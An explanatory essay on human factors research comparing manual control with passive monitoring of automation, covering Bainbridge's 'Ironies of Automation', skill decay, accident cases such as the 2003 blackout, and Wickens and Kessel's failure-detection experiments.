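# Passive monitoring, active control and the detection of automation failures

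## Controlling, monitoring and noticing a failure

When a machine takes over a task, the person who used to do it stays on to supervise the machine and step in when it fails. Airline pilots and the operators of power stations and chemical plants have worked this way for decades. Drivers of cars that steer themselves, and programmers and doctors who check the output of AI systems, now do something similar. Since the 1960s, human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have tried to find out whether a supervisor notices a failure as readily as someone doing the task by hand, and whether the supervisor can still correct it.

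Micalizzi (1981), in *The Structure of Processing Resource Demands in Monitoring Automatic Systems*, presented the arguments for human control and for automation. Supporters of human control expect an active person to stay more alert and to adapt faster when something breaks. Supporters of automation reply that a person who no longer has to steer can attend to other things, and that machines can do some jobs humans can't. Micalizzi reviewed the experiments available by then and found that neither arrangement was clearly better.

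### Flying by hand and watching the autopilot

Suppose a pilot has to hold an airliner at 10,000 feet on a fixed heading. She can do it by hand. She reads the instruments, judges how far the aircraft has strayed, moves the control yoke and thrust levers, sees what happens and corrects again. This is active control, also called manual control, because her inputs run the system. She can instead switch on the autopilot, which moves the controls, and the autothrottle, which sets the thrust. She then reads the same instruments only to check that the aircraft is where it should be, and she acts only if it isn't. This is passive monitoring.

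In real cockpits, a pilot can also control the aircraft in one respect while monitoring it in another. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) describes several systems that each take over a different part of the job. A flight director calculates and displays the control movement the aircraft needs, and the pilot makes it by hand. A flight management computer handles navigation by tracking the aircraft's position and directing it to each point in turn on a route the pilot entered before departure. An alerting system checks the instruments for faults and recommends remedies. "She flew by hand" can therefore describe quite different amounts of work.

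Each role has an advantage in detecting failures. A pilot who flies by hand feels how far she has to move the yoke and knows which of the aircraft's movements she caused, whereas a pilot who monitors has only what she sees. But flying by hand takes attention, so the monitoring pilot has more to spare. Wickens and Kessel (1977), in *The Effects of Participatory Mode and Task Workload on the Detection of Dynamic System Failures*, weighed these considerations and concluded that theory alone could not predict which role would detect failures better.

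### Noticing, diagnosing and correcting

Automation can fail by stopping, by continuing to run but doing the wrong thing, or by not handling or reporting a fault that its designers meant it to catch. In each case the person has to notice that something is wrong (detection), work out what it is (diagnosis) and correct it (recovery). In *Is Something Wrong?*, a review of research on failure detection, Gawron (2019) credits a version of this three-part division to Curry and Gai, who proposed it in 1976.

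A person can succeed at detecting a failure and still go wrong in diagnosing it or recovering from it. Suppose a pilot is watching the autopilot, and the instrument that shows the angle of the wings begins to indicate a slow bank to the left. She notices within two seconds, blames the autopilot, disconnects it and turns the yoke to the right. If the instrument was at fault, the aircraft was flying level until she took over, and she has just put it into a bank. If the autopilot really has failed, she may identify this correctly but overcorrect because she is out of practice, so that the aircraft swings from side to side. She could also recover without a diagnosis, by switching everything off and levelling the wings with the help of a second instrument.

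An autopilot controls the pitch of the nose and the roll of the wings separately. Gawron describes a 1968 simulator study by Vreuls and colleagues in which some pilots responded incorrectly when one of these axes failed. Some disengaged the axis that was still working, and others disengaged the whole autopilot.

Casner and colleagues gave 16 working airline pilots faulty instruments in a Boeing 747-400 simulator, having disabled the warnings without telling them. When the heading indicator malfunctioned, 15 of the 16 said something was wrong, but only 10 checked it against another instrument and only 9 diagnosed the fault. When the altimeter lagged, all 16 noticed and 13 diagnosed the fault correctly, but 12 strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude, so at least nine both diagnosed the fault and left their altitude. Recording only whether the pilots noticed would have given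 a nearly perfect result. The test was harsher than an ordinary flight, since the copilot worked for the experimenters and had agreed not to point out problems.

### How researchers score detection

To notice odd behaviour, a person needs what researchers call an internal model, a learned expectation of how the system responds to inputs. An experienced pilot expects a certain turn of the yoke to produce a certain rate of roll, and knows how much the response varies from one moment to the next. Micalizzi describes an operator who keeps comparing this model with the actual system and reports a failure once the gap between them passes a personal threshold. In Wickens and Kessel's account, evidence for a gap builds up over time, so a person who waits a little longer will usually judge better. Waiting helps only up to a point, because someone who spends long enough with a faulty system begins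 to take its new behaviour for normal.

The threshold for reporting a failure affects scores, because a person with a low threshold reports early and often, while a cautious person waits. Experimenters therefore record hits (reports of failures that happened), false alarms (reports of failures that did not happen) and detection latency (the time from the start of a failure to the report).

In Wickens and Kessel's study, participants pressed a trigger whenever they thought the behaviour of a simulated system had changed. A press within six seconds of a change counted as a hit. The researchers chose six seconds because, in trial runs, presses peaked about three seconds after a change and had settled to a background level by six. They divided the rest of each session into six-second stretches and calculated the share that contained a false alarm. A press in the seventh second therefore counted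 as both a miss and a false alarm.

Latency also depends heavily on the kind of fault. In a 1997 simulator study by Beringer and Harris, which Gawron summarises, pilots took between 1.09 and 4.88 seconds to respond when the autopilot suddenly rolled the aircraft, but between 12.7 and 263 seconds when the attitude indicator drifted slowly. Comparing latencies across experiments makes little sense unless the faults were alike.

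A hypothetical example shows why speed and accuracy should be considered together. Ana and Ben each watch an autopilot through 20 failures and 100 six-second periods without a failure.

| Invented figures | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 14 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Misses | 6 | 2 |
| False alarms | 10 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Average latency of hits | 2 seconds | 3 seconds |

Ana is the better watcher judged by latency alone, but she missed more failures than Ben. Her average latency also makes her look a little better than she is, because it covers only the 14 failures she reported. The six she missed have no latency, and they may well have been harder to detect.

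Counting only hits would also mislead, since anybody can score 20 out of 20 by pressing the button all the time. Researchers therefore use the area under the ROC curve, which plots hits against false alarms as a person becomes more willing to report a failure. An area of 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect accuracy. With a single pair of rates, the simplest estimate of the area is (1 + hit rate − false alarm rate) ÷ 2. That gives Ana (1 + 0.7 − 0.1) ÷ 2 = 0.8 and Ben (1 + 0.9 − 0.1) ÷ 2 = 0.9. Someone who presses constantly has a hit rate and a false alarm rate of 1, and so scores 0.5.

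In *The Internal Model*, Kessel and Wickens included speed in the score by multiplying the area by ten and subtracting the latency in seconds. Ana then scores 8 − 2 = 6 and Ben scores 9 − 3 = 6. They tie because the formula treats one second as equivalent to 0.1 of area, and Kessel and Wickens admitted that their units were somewhat arbitrary. Whether Ana or Ben is better for an airline depends on the fault. If the aircraft is beyond saving two and a half seconds after the failure starts, Ben's typical response comes too late. If the danger takes a minute to develop, his extra second does no harm and he catches four failures that Ana misses.

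### What a watcher can lose

An internal model is lasting knowledge of how a system behaves. Situation awareness is knowledge of the system's current state, what that state means and what will happen next. A pilot with good situation awareness knows that she is at 10,000 feet, that this is too high for her distance from the airport, and that she will overshoot unless she starts down now. She can lose this awareness during ten minutes of daydreaming and still understand how the aircraft flies.

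A person is out of the loop when they have given up control and are slower or worse at taking it back as a result. Slides by SA Technologies, a consultancy founded by the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley, divide the problem into detecting that the system has failed and then understanding what state it is in. Merat, Seppelt and colleagues (2018), in *The "Out-of-the-Loop" concept in automated driving*, complained that researchers had no agreed meaning for the term. They proposed to separate drivers who are in, on and out of the loop, according to whether they physically control the car and how closely they monitor the situation. Micalizzi, by contrast, applied "out of the loop" to anybody who monitors passively. This usage can lead researchers to assume that passive monitors are worse at taking over, which should be tested by experiment.

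Skill decay is the loss of a learned skill through lack of use. According to Casner and colleagues, aviation law lets a pilot who has not flown for almost two years fly alone when she can steer by looking outside, but the limit is six months if she wants to fly under the more demanding rules for instrument flight. Airline pilots fly constantly, but they practise only the parts of the job that the automation leaves to them. This is one reason Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that monitors need the skills of controllers and get little chance to keep them. Long periods of monitoring have other hazards, including the vigilance decrement, which is a fall in detection as a person goes on looking for rare events, and complacency, which means checking a machine less often than its reliability warrants.

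### Three different questions

The claim that monitoring makes people worse at catching failures may be about the effect of the role, the training or the passage of years. Each effect needs a different experiment.

To find out whether a person notices more while controlling than while watching, a researcher has to put comparable people in both roles and give them the same failures. Wickens and Kessel did this with five students in basic flight training, who reported changes faster when they were controlling, though slightly less accurately. Wickens and Kessel knew of two earlier direct comparisons, one by Young and one by Ephrath, which had reached opposite conclusions.

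Wickens and Kessel could not tell whether practice at controlling a system makes people better at monitoring it, because each of their students alternated between the two roles. Students still had what they learned while controlling when they switched to monitoring. Kessel and Wickens therefore trained separate groups in a later experiment and then moved some of the participants from one role to the other.

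Testing whether a skill fades after long monitoring requires people who once had the skill and have since spent years leaving the work to a machine, so a few days in a laboratory are not enough. The 16 pilots in the 747 simulator fit that description. They averaged nearly 18,000 flight hours, about three quarters of them in aircraft with a flight management computer. But Casner and colleagues did not compare how well those pilots caught faults when flying by hand and when on autopilot, so their failure tests don't show whether controlling or monitoring is better when something fails.

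The answers can differ. A pilot might catch a fault sooner today with the autopilot on, because she has attention to spare, even as she loses the ability to deal with it. The remedies differ too. If the role at the moment of failure matters most, pilots should fly by hand in the phases of flight where a fault would be most dangerous. If earlier practice matters most, flying schools should teach hand-flying thoroughly before they introduce the autopilot. If skills fade, even thorough training wears off, and airlines have to keep paying for practice throughout a pilot's career.

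## Bainbridge's argument that monitors need the skills of controllers

Lisanne Bainbridge was a psychologist at University College London who studied how people run industrial plants. She presented *Ironies of Automation* at a conference in 1982 and published it the next year. She wrote mainly about process plants, such as chemical works and power stations, where operators in a control room keep temperatures, pressures and flows at their intended values. She used "irony" to mean a combination of circumstances whose result is the opposite of what one would expect. Her main example is that the more advanced a plant's control system is, the more important its human operator may be.

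Bainbridge began with the designer, who may see operators as unreliable and want to eliminate them. Designers make mistakes too, and she thought these could be a major source of trouble in plants, though she conceded that people who had collected figures were reluctant to publish them. Designers also automate only what they know how to automate, so operators must do the rest, including watching the plant, working out what has gone wrong and taking over when the automation can't cope. This takes skill at controlling the plant, lasting knowledge of how it behaves and an up-to-date picture of its state. People acquire all three by running the plant and seeing what their actions do, and lose them when they stop, as they mostly have in an automated plant. Bainbridge's paradox is that automation leaves the operator with a task that only somebody already in control could do.

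### What an operator needs in order to take over

Her first example concerns an operator who moves a plant from one steady level to another. Suppose the operator has to heat a tank from 60 to 80 degrees by opening a steam valve, and the thermometer takes several minutes to show the effect. An experienced operator opens the valve by about the right amount, eases it back before the thermometer reads 80, and lets the temperature settle. A beginner waits for the reading, finds that the tank has passed 80, shuts the valve too far and sends the temperature below the target. Bainbridge cited several studies in which experienced operators made as few actions as possible and the plant moved smoothly, whereas beginners made it swing back and forth.

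Bainbridge added that physical skills deteriorate without use, particularly the judgement of how large a correction to make and when to make it. A once-skilled operator who has spent years monitoring may now perform like a beginner.

An operator who is out of practice can't plan a series of valve movements in advance, so he has to make one, wait for the reading and make another. If the temperature comes out wrong, he can't tell whether the plant is faulty or he misjudged the valve, because his internal model of the plant has become unreliable. His poor control therefore makes faults harder to diagnose, and he must correct his own errors as well as the original fault. By the time he takes over, something has probably already gone wrong and the plant needs unusual handling. Bainbridge concluded that a person taking over should be more skilled than the average operator and have less to do.

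Long-term knowledge of the plant matters most when a fault is unfamiliar. Operators who have learned how a plant can behave by running it can use that knowledge to work out something to try. Bainbridge saw two obstacles for people who only monitor. People recall knowledge more easily the more often they use it, and she gave the example of a school subject that her readers had passed an exam in and never thought about since. This kind of knowledge also develops only when people use it and find out whether it worked. Trainees who are taught the theory in a classroom without practical exercises will probably not understand or remember much of it.

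An operator's picture of the plant's current state, which Bainbridge called working storage, can go out of date during a single shift. It includes what an operator in control has predicted, decided and intends to do next, as well as the current readings. Building it up takes time. She reported that operators of hand-controlled plants would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Somebody who must take over from a failed automatic controller in the next minute has to act on very little information.

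Bainbridge argued that if operators only watch the plant and call a supervisor when something looks wrong, a supervisor who hasn't practised controlling it either will be no better able to take over.

Most people monitoring automated plants in the early 1980s had previously run plants by hand. Bainbridge reported some concern that the new systems were "riding on their skills", which later operators could not be expected to have. If so, the good record of the first automated plants is weak evidence of how well later plants will do. She had no data for this concern. Testing it requires comparing monitors who once controlled a system with monitors who never did, as Kessel and Wickens did on a small scale in the laboratory.

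### Two further problems with watching

Bainbridge made two arguments about monitoring that do not depend on operators losing their skills. First, she cited Norman Mackworth's vigilance experiments to argue that even a highly motivated person cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. Plants sometimes made operators write down readings at intervals to keep them attentive, but people can copy numbers without taking in what they are.

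She also qualified the advantage of manual control. Manual operators will notice odd behaviour in the variables they watch to control the plant, but they may be just as bad as monitors at noticing changes in the others. The operator heating the tank by hand will probably notice that it responds sluggishly to steam, but may well miss a falling level in the next tank. On this view, controlling a system helps a person detect only failures that disturb the part under control.

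Bainbridge also argued that monitoring a computer's decisions is an impossible task for the operator. Engineers install a computer because it decides faster than a person, takes more factors into account and applies more exact criteria. A person therefore can't check, as the decisions are made, that the computer is following its rules correctly, and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. But if the engineers brought in the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough for the job, it is unclear why that judgement should be good enough to approve the results.

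Bainbridge's argument rests on logic, and it applies to fewer errors than it seems to. Suppose a computer chooses the cheapest mixture of fuels for a boiler every ten seconds. An operator could not confirm that each mixture was the cheapest, but she could still see that the boiler was overheating, because recognising a dangerous result is much easier than finding the best setting. The argument holds for errors whose effects look normal, such as a mixture that costs 5% too much, and for errors whose effects show only when it is too late.

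### Her remedies and the trouble with each

For rare events that need a quick response, Bainbridge wanted alarms and, if necessary, alarms on the alarms. Without them, nobody could quickly find the right part of a plant with many automatic controllers. She warned that a mass of flashing red lights would confuse operators, so the system should also help to sort out which alarms matter. Designers could show the target value beside the actual one, but operators won't keep looking at a screen if the computer hardly ever fails. A computer that can work out the target value can also compare it with the actual one and sound the alarm itself. Operators who are used to computer displays may also lose them in an emergency, so she favoured a proposal to wire the main instruments directly to the plant.

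Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. But an automatic controller corrects deviations, so it can mask a fault by compensating for it until the fault is beyond control. Designers would therefore have to make the automation monitor process variables for unusual movements as well. If operators are to follow the computer's decisions in detail, the computer would also have to decide by methods and at a speed that people can follow, even when a less transparent method would work better.

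Bainbridge objected to others' suggestion of adding artificial failures to keep monitors alert, arguing that operators would stop trusting the computer. She cited a study in which computer assistance made performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer.

The best way to handle a missing picture of the plant depends on how much time there is:

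- If shutting down is simple and cheap, the system should do it automatically.
- If the plant can run on safely for several minutes, the operator can use them to work out what is happening.
- If a failure develops within seconds, even an operator in control could do nothing useful, so the response must be automatic and reliable. Where engineers can't provide that and the cost of failure is unacceptable, she wrote, nobody should build the plant.

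In situations between the last two cases, operators can gain time by using responses they have rehearsed until they are automatic. This requires frequent practice on a realistic simulator and confidence that the training covers every category of failure.

To preserve skill, Bainbridge proposed letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift. Where this seemed laughable, she recommended practice on simulators. A crude simulator is enough to teach the basic behaviour of a plant, but operators need an expensive one to learn fast, accurate reactions. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so trainers should teach general strategies for solving problems instead of fixed responses. Written procedures can't cover every fault either, and Bainbridge found it ironic that companies train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to supply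 intelligence when the instructions don't apply. Operators at least get practice when a plant often goes wrong, so companies may need to spend the most on training at their most reliable plants.

### Which premises the evidence supports

The evidence that skills fade without use is more mixed than Bainbridge's account suggests. *Effects of training on short- and long-term skill retention* (Sauer, Hockey and Wastell, 2000) reports a study in which 25 people learned to look after a simulated spacecraft life-support system. Automatic controllers kept oxygen, carbon dioxide, pressure, temperature and humidity within limits, and the participants watched them and took over when something failed. Some learned fixed procedures for dealing with faults, while others learned how the parts of the system affect one another. Eight months later, 17 of the 25 returned without having practised. The researchers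 had expected a general decline in performance but did not find one. On complex faults, however, participants concentrated more on the main control task than they had before.

That shift in attention matters because Sauer and colleagues think people under strain protect their main task by neglecting others, which could hide a loss of skill. Control room operators have many other tasks they could neglect. The study also had few participants, none of whom had spent years learning the system and then years away from it. Its results are still hard to reconcile with a general rule that unused skills fade within months.

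Sauer and colleagues also summarised earlier research, which found that people forget very little of continuous control skills, even over long periods, but forget step-by-step procedures more readily. These findings support Bainbridge's argument about memory better than her most vivid example. An operator who is out of practice may still be able to steady the temperature but have forgotten the order in which to close the valves for a shutdown.

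Researchers have mostly studied shorter gaps without practice than the ones Bainbridge worried about. *Factors Influencing Attenuating Skill Decay in High-Risk Industries* (2022) is a review of 58 studies. In the experiments among them, the gap averaged about 17 weeks, and the longest was three years. The review found that skill loss depends on the task, the training and the person, and that small refreshers help people retain complex cognitive skills. The finding on refreshers supports Bainbridge's remedy, but experiments with an average gap of four months provide little evidence about what a monitor has lost after ten years.

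Her premise about the up-to-date picture is also open to dispute. Some researchers hold that more automation makes routine work easier and improves performance, but leaves people less aware of the situation and less able to cope when the automation fails. They call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested this claim with licensed nuclear crews in a full-scale control-room simulator. Crews with more automation had better situation awareness and handled failures no worse.

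Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, who had proposed the effect, disputed the result in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020). They pointed out that the automation, which helped crews work through procedures, never failed; the failure was in a plant valve. The awareness measure recorded whether operators knew which readings were important, but the theory concerns whether they knew the current values of those readings. There were also only eight crews in each condition, perhaps too few to reveal a difference.

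These objections are fair, though a broken valve is the sort of abnormal condition that Bainbridge expected operators to deal with. The experiment is therefore some evidence that automation need not hurt when the plant breaks but the automation keeps working. Wickens and colleagues' own analysis of 18 studies supported the opposite trend, but they conceded that those studies included few real operators in complex settings, and regard the question as open.

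### Accidents that fit the argument

In *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years* (2017), Barry Strauch, who investigated accidents for the US National Transportation Safety Board, compared Bainbridge's claims with accidents on ships, aircraft and pipelines. His closest match involved a cruise ship whose captain and staff captain had entered the wrong sea state into the automatic navigation system, and the ship began to wander. They raised the steering limit to silence the alarms, which made the problem worse, and then handed over to the second mate. When the turns grew sharper, he switched to manual steering, as sailors learn to do, and made the ship swing further each way. It heeled to 24 degrees, and 298 of the 4,454 people on board were injured.

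Strauch quotes Bainbridge's passage about the operator who sets a plant oscillating, and the case closely resembles it. But he gives no evidence that the second mate's steering had deteriorated through lack of practice. The mate did not know which settings his superiors had chosen, and the investigators blamed those settings and poor training in the navigation system. The case supports Bainbridge's claim that operators need an up-to-date picture of the system better than her claim that unused skills fade.

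A turboprop crash near Columbus, Ohio, in 1994 fits Bainbridge's argument less well. The captain had failed two flight examinations before passing each on the second attempt, and Strauch argues that the autopilot had since concealed his weaknesses. On the final approach the autopilot flew the correct path, but the pilot had to control the speed, and he let it fall until the aircraft could no longer stay in the air. He failed to monitor the speed even though he was actively controlling it, which is a worse lapse than those Bainbridge expected of manual operators.

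Strauch also describes three landing accidents, in 1984, 2009 and 2013, in which crews believed that the automatic throttle was controlling their speed and did not notice that the speed was wrong. In the 2013 accident, a Boeing 777 hit the edge of the runway at San Francisco. The airline told its pilots to use full automation as much as possible and discouraged even occasional flying by hand, the opposite of Bainbridge's advice.

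A list of accidents can show that something happens, but not how often, or whether people flying by hand would have done better. In *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012) also argued from published cases that the ironies persist, but admitted that they could not determine how widespread the problems are. Accidents have become rarer. According to Strauch, two or three major airline accidents a year were not uncommon in the United States around 1983, but when he wrote there had been no fatal accident involving a commercial jet there since 2013. He credits better equipment, training and oversight, among other things.

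This decline is consistent with Bainbridge's argument, which concerns what happens once an emergency has begun. As an invented example, suppose a plant run by hand has 100 emergencies in ten years and its operators resolve 95, leaving five accidents. After automation there are only ten emergencies, and the out-of-practice operators resolve eight, leaving two accidents. The plant has become safer even though the operators' success rate has fallen from 95% to 80%. Bainbridge's remedies would be worth paying for if they prevented the remaining two accidents.

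### Whether an alarm can do the noticing

Bainbridge relied on alarms to notice rare faults, so her case for keeping operators skilled rests mainly on diagnosis and recovery. But alarms cover only the conditions their designers thought to include, and they may fail, so it still matters whether a controller or a monitor is better at noticing faults.

This happened at FirstEnergy, an Ohio electricity company, on 14 August 2003. IT World Canada reported that the alarm software began to malfunction by 2:40 p.m. Its server failed a minute later, and the backup server failed at 2:54. When the first power line went out at 3:05, operators received no alarm, and they noticed the trouble only at 3:42, when the lights in their own building flickered. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout* (2003) that three high-voltage lines had gone out without the operators'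 knowledge, and that the blackout eventually cut power to 50 million people. The official inquiry by the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, *Causes of the August 14th Blackout*, found that the company had no procedures to keep operators aware of whether their monitoring tools were working. A second alarm that sounded when the first one failed would have alerted them, so the case also supports Bainbridge's call for alarms on alarms.

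Even when an alarm sounds, people may not know what is wrong. When an oil pipeline burst near Marshall, Michigan, in 2010, alarms went off almost at once in a control centre hundreds of miles away. The operators took them for a harmless gap in the flow of oil. They restarted the pumps twice to close the gap, which pushed more oil into a river, and they misread the alarms for more than 17 hours. They called in their supervisors, who accepted the mistaken diagnosis. In 1987 a passenger train crash killed 16 people after the crew had silenced an alarm, a habit Strauch blames on frequent false alarms.

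Alarms can therefore do much of the detecting when designers have foreseen the fault and somebody checks that the alarm works. The pipeline operators detected their failure immediately, but this did not help because they lacked the knowledge to interpret it.

### Treating people as replaceable parts

In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) named an assumption that Bainbridge had not addressed explicitly, the substitution principle. It is the belief that designers can replace a person with a machine in one part of a job without changing the rest. They argue that this works only if the parts do not affect one another. In a control room they do, because an operator who hands control of a valve to a machine also loses the practice of controlling it.

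Hollnagel and Dekker find similar ironies in the usual ways of improving human performance. Procedures describe work as planners imagine it, so workers have to adapt them to the work they actually face. In one study they cite, anaesthetic teams had to go through an elaborate set-up before each operation to make a new monitoring system usable. Training people to do only what the job specifies discourages this flexibility. Hollnagel and Dekker therefore regard variation in how people work as an asset, whereas designers usually try to remove it. Their argument adds a warning to Bainbridge's remedies, since a company could give its operators many hours in a simulator but teach them only to repeat approved responses.

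Their paper contains an argument and examples but no experiment, so it does not establish how much freedom operators should have. Improvisation also has drawbacks. The officers on the cruise ship were adapting to circumstances when they raised the steering limit to stop the alarms.

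## Tracking experiments in which controllers noticed changes sooner than monitors

In 1969 Young compared controlling a system with watching it, in an experiment that Wickens and Kessel later summarised. Some participants steered while others watched a display of somebody else's steering. Both groups had to report when the same movement of the controls suddenly began to have a larger or smaller effect, or a different kind of effect. The watchers took two to five times as long as those steering to report the change.

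Young's comparison put the watchers at a disadvantage. A person who is steering adjusts to a change, often without thinking about it, which brings the system back towards its normal behaviour. The watchers therefore saw a display from which the person steering had already removed some of the evidence of the change. The display also showed only the error, the gap between where the system was and where it should have been, so the watchers couldn't see what was causing it.

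Wickens and Kessel wanted to compare controllers and monitors more fairly and to find out why monitors had done better in Ephrath's simulated landing. They suspected that workload explained the disagreement between Ephrath's study and Young's, because Ephrath's participants had more to do, so they varied workload in their own experiment.

### A cursor that changes its behaviour

Each of their five students used a joystick to keep a cursor on a target that moved along a smooth, partly predictable path on a 3-by-4-inch screen. A random disturbance also pushed the cursor, as gusts of wind push an aircraft.

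The failure was a change in how the cursor responded to the joystick. Normally the cursor mostly moved while the operator held the joystick to one side and stopped when they let go. After a failure, it mostly sped up while they held the joystick to one side and kept moving when they let go. Wickens and Kessel described the mixture with the formula (1 − *a*)/*s* + *a*/*s*², where the first term is the normally dominant response, the second term is the one that dominated after a failure, and *a* is the share of the second. In normal running *a* was 0.3, and in a failure it jumped to 0.9.

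If a student holds the stick one unit to the right, the formula gives a cursor speed of (1 − *a*) + *at* after *t* seconds. When he lets go, the (1 − *a*) term disappears and the *at* term remains. If he pushes for one second, the speeds are as follows.

| Cursor speed, in arbitrary units | Normal (*a* = 0.3) | Failed (*a* = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| As the push begins | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| After one second | 1.0 | 1.0 |
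| Just after he lets go | 0.3 | 0.9 |

After the failure, the cursor hardly moves at first and then does not stop. To control it, the student has to push the other way before it reaches the target, so he must think further ahead than before.

In the watching condition, a simulated autopilot moved the cursor, correcting in proportion to the error after a short delay. Wickens and Kessel set the delay separately for each student, so that the autopilot's error in normal running matched his own. Otherwise, a student might have watched a steadier cursor than the one he controlled, which alone would have made failures stand out more. Once a failure began, the student could change how he steered, whereas the autopilot kept applying the same rule.

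The students practised for two days and then provided data for three. Each trial lasted 150 seconds and contained four or six failures. The computer introduced a failure only when the cursor was close to the target, because otherwise the cursor sometimes jumped and revealed the failure. When the student pressed the trigger, the system returned to normal over four seconds. If he did not press it within six seconds, the system returned to normal anyway. In each role, each student faced 30 failures with no other task and another 60 while doing a second task.

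### Why either role might win

Wickens and Kessel thought that controllers had a more exact internal model than monitors. A controller knows what he has just done with the stick, so he can predict closely what the cursor should do. A monitor who sees the cursor drift left can't easily tell whether the autopilot or the disturbance moved it. He has to accept a wider range of behaviour as normal, so he is more likely to miss a small abnormality.

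A controller also gets information beyond what the screen shows, through proprioception, the sense of one's own position and movement. If he adjusts to the failure, the cursor stays near the target but his hand has to move differently. If he doesn't adjust, his hand moves as before but the cursor strays from the target. In both cases, the relation between his hand movements and the cursor's movements has changed.

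The same adjustment can also make a change harder for the controller to detect. If he adapts quickly, the cursor looks normal and he can notice the change only by feel. Earlier experiments suggested that people rely on their eyes when sight and feel disagree. Wickens and Kessel cited McDonnell's observation that people sometimes adapted successfully to a change without detecting it. So a person can mask a fault just as an automatic controller can. Someone monitoring an autopilot that does not adapt sees the error grow, and he has less to do because he needn't choose and make movements.

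A second task might reduce that last advantage. Wickens and Kessel expected it to draw less attention away from a demanding job such as steering than from an easy one such as watching. Controllers must also keep looking at the cursor to steer, so they continue to collect the information they need to detect a failure.

### Slower reports but more hits

All five students reported failures faster when they were controlling. Wickens and Kessel judged monitoring to be slightly more accurate, though only three of the five students were more accurate as monitors both with and without the second task. Two students' results from the trials without a second task show how much the trade-off between speed and accuracy varied.

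| Share of periods in which the student pressed the trigger | Controlling | Watching |
|---|---|---|
| M.A., after a failure (hits) | 50% | 83% |
| M.A., no failure (false alarms) | 7.5% | 5.8% |
| E.L., after a failure (hits) | 77% | 83% |
| E.L., no failure (false alarms) | 5% | 12% |

Watching made M.A. slower but considerably more accurate than steering did. He caught 15 of 30 failures when steering and 25 of 30 when watching. Six trials contain roughly 120 six-second periods without a failure, so his false alarm rates of 0.075 when steering and 0.058 when watching correspond to about nine and seven false alarms. The simple formula for the area under the ROC curve gives (1 + 0.5 − 0.075) ÷ 2 = 0.71 for steering and (1 + 0.833 − 0.058) ÷ 2 = 0.89 for watching. Wickens and Kessel took their areas from published tables, which can give different values.

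E.L. caught 23 failures when steering and 25 when watching, but his false alarms rose from about six to about 14. His area is 0.86 in both roles. He seems to have been more ready to press the trigger when watching, but no better at telling failures from normal running.

Averaged over the five students, the hit rate in these trials was about 48% when controlling and 69% when watching, and the false alarm rates were about 12% and 14%. "Slightly less accurate" understates the controllers' errors, since they missed about half the failures. If a fault developed slowly enough to leave several seconds to spare, these students would have been safer watching.

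The missed failures also complicate the comparison of speed, because the controllers' average latency leaves out about half of the failures and the watchers' average leaves out about three in ten. If the missed failures were harder to spot, leaving them out explains part of the controllers' lead.

The timing of the reports suggests that controllers did nonetheless notice failures sooner. When they noticed a failure, they mostly did so early, and the rate of new reports then dropped sharply. The watchers' reports were spread more evenly over the six seconds. Wickens and Kessel concluded that controllers had an extra source of evidence that was strong for the first second or two and then faded. After that, controllers had only the screen, which provided them with less evidence than it did the watchers because they had adapted to the failure.

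Later accounts tend to omit this tradeoff between speed and accuracy. *The Structure of Processing Resource Demands in Monitoring Automatic Systems* credits Wickens and Kessel's 1979 article on the work with showing that controllers were both faster and more accurate than monitors. The hit rates in the 1977 report don't support that conclusion.

### Whether controllers feel the failure

Wickens and Kessel thought the extra evidence came from the feel of the hand. To check, they averaged the students' movements over many failures, aligned at the start of each one. Hand speed rose before the students reported anything, as one would expect if they were adapting. The error on the screen grew more when the autopilot was steering than when a student was, which also suggests the students were adapting.

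Among students who watched, the best predictor of response time was the size of the error 0.6 seconds after the failure, and larger errors went with faster reports. Errors were also smaller on the failures these watchers missed than on those they caught. For controllers, the size of the error was again the best predictor, followed by hand speed, which had a modest correlation with response time.

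These results show that information about the change was available from the controllers' hand movements before they responded, but not that the controllers used it. A student who notices early that the cursor is moving abnormally may move his hand faster as a result, so the faster movement may be an effect of detection rather than a cue to it.

Kessel and Wickens tested the explanation more directly in 1978, in an experiment that Gawron describes. Participants steered with a joystick that either resisted the hand with a force of 520 grams or did not resist it at all. Kessel and Wickens expected that removing the resistance would make controllers worse at detecting failures, as it should if they detect failures by feel, but it did not.

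This result weakens the explanation without ruling it out. A person moving a loose joystick still senses the hand's position and speed, but not the push of the spring. The experiment therefore counts against the idea that controllers rely on force. They may rely on the position and movement of the hand, or they may simply see that the cursor hasn't done what they intended. In the second case, the advantage comes from the more exact expectation people have when they make the inputs themselves. Separating these possibilities would require an experiment that removes the feel of the movement but leaves the person in control, which is much harder than removing the spring's force.

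A pilot using a control that gives little physical feedback should lose much of the advantage of flying by hand if controllers depend on feel, but keep it if they depend on knowing their own inputs.

### Adding a second task

In part of the 1977 experiment, the students also had to keep a second, unstable cursor centred by pressing on a small control with the other hand. This task had an easy and a difficult version. Wickens and Kessel told the students to give it priority, so that any shortage of attention would affect steering and failure detection.

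Adding the task made detection slower and less accurate by about the same amount in both roles. Making the task harder worsened the students' steering but hardly affected their detection. Controllers' advantage in detection speed did not change, so this kind of workload did not explain the conflict between Young's result and Ephrath's.

In a conference paper from the same year, with three participants, Wickens and Kessel had reported that the controllers' advantage increased as the workload rose. The version with five students showed no such increase. Because the result changed with only two more participants, neither version is strong evidence about whether workload affects the controllers' advantage.

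Wickens and Kessel had two explanations for why steering did not interfere with detecting failures. One was that the two jobs share mental work, since a person who is steering has to follow the error anyway. The other was that people have one supply of attention for perceiving and deciding and another for making movements, so steering, which mainly adds movement, takes little of the attention needed to notice a failure. This would also explain why the difficult version of the second task did so little harm, since it looked much the same as the easy version and mainly required more movement.

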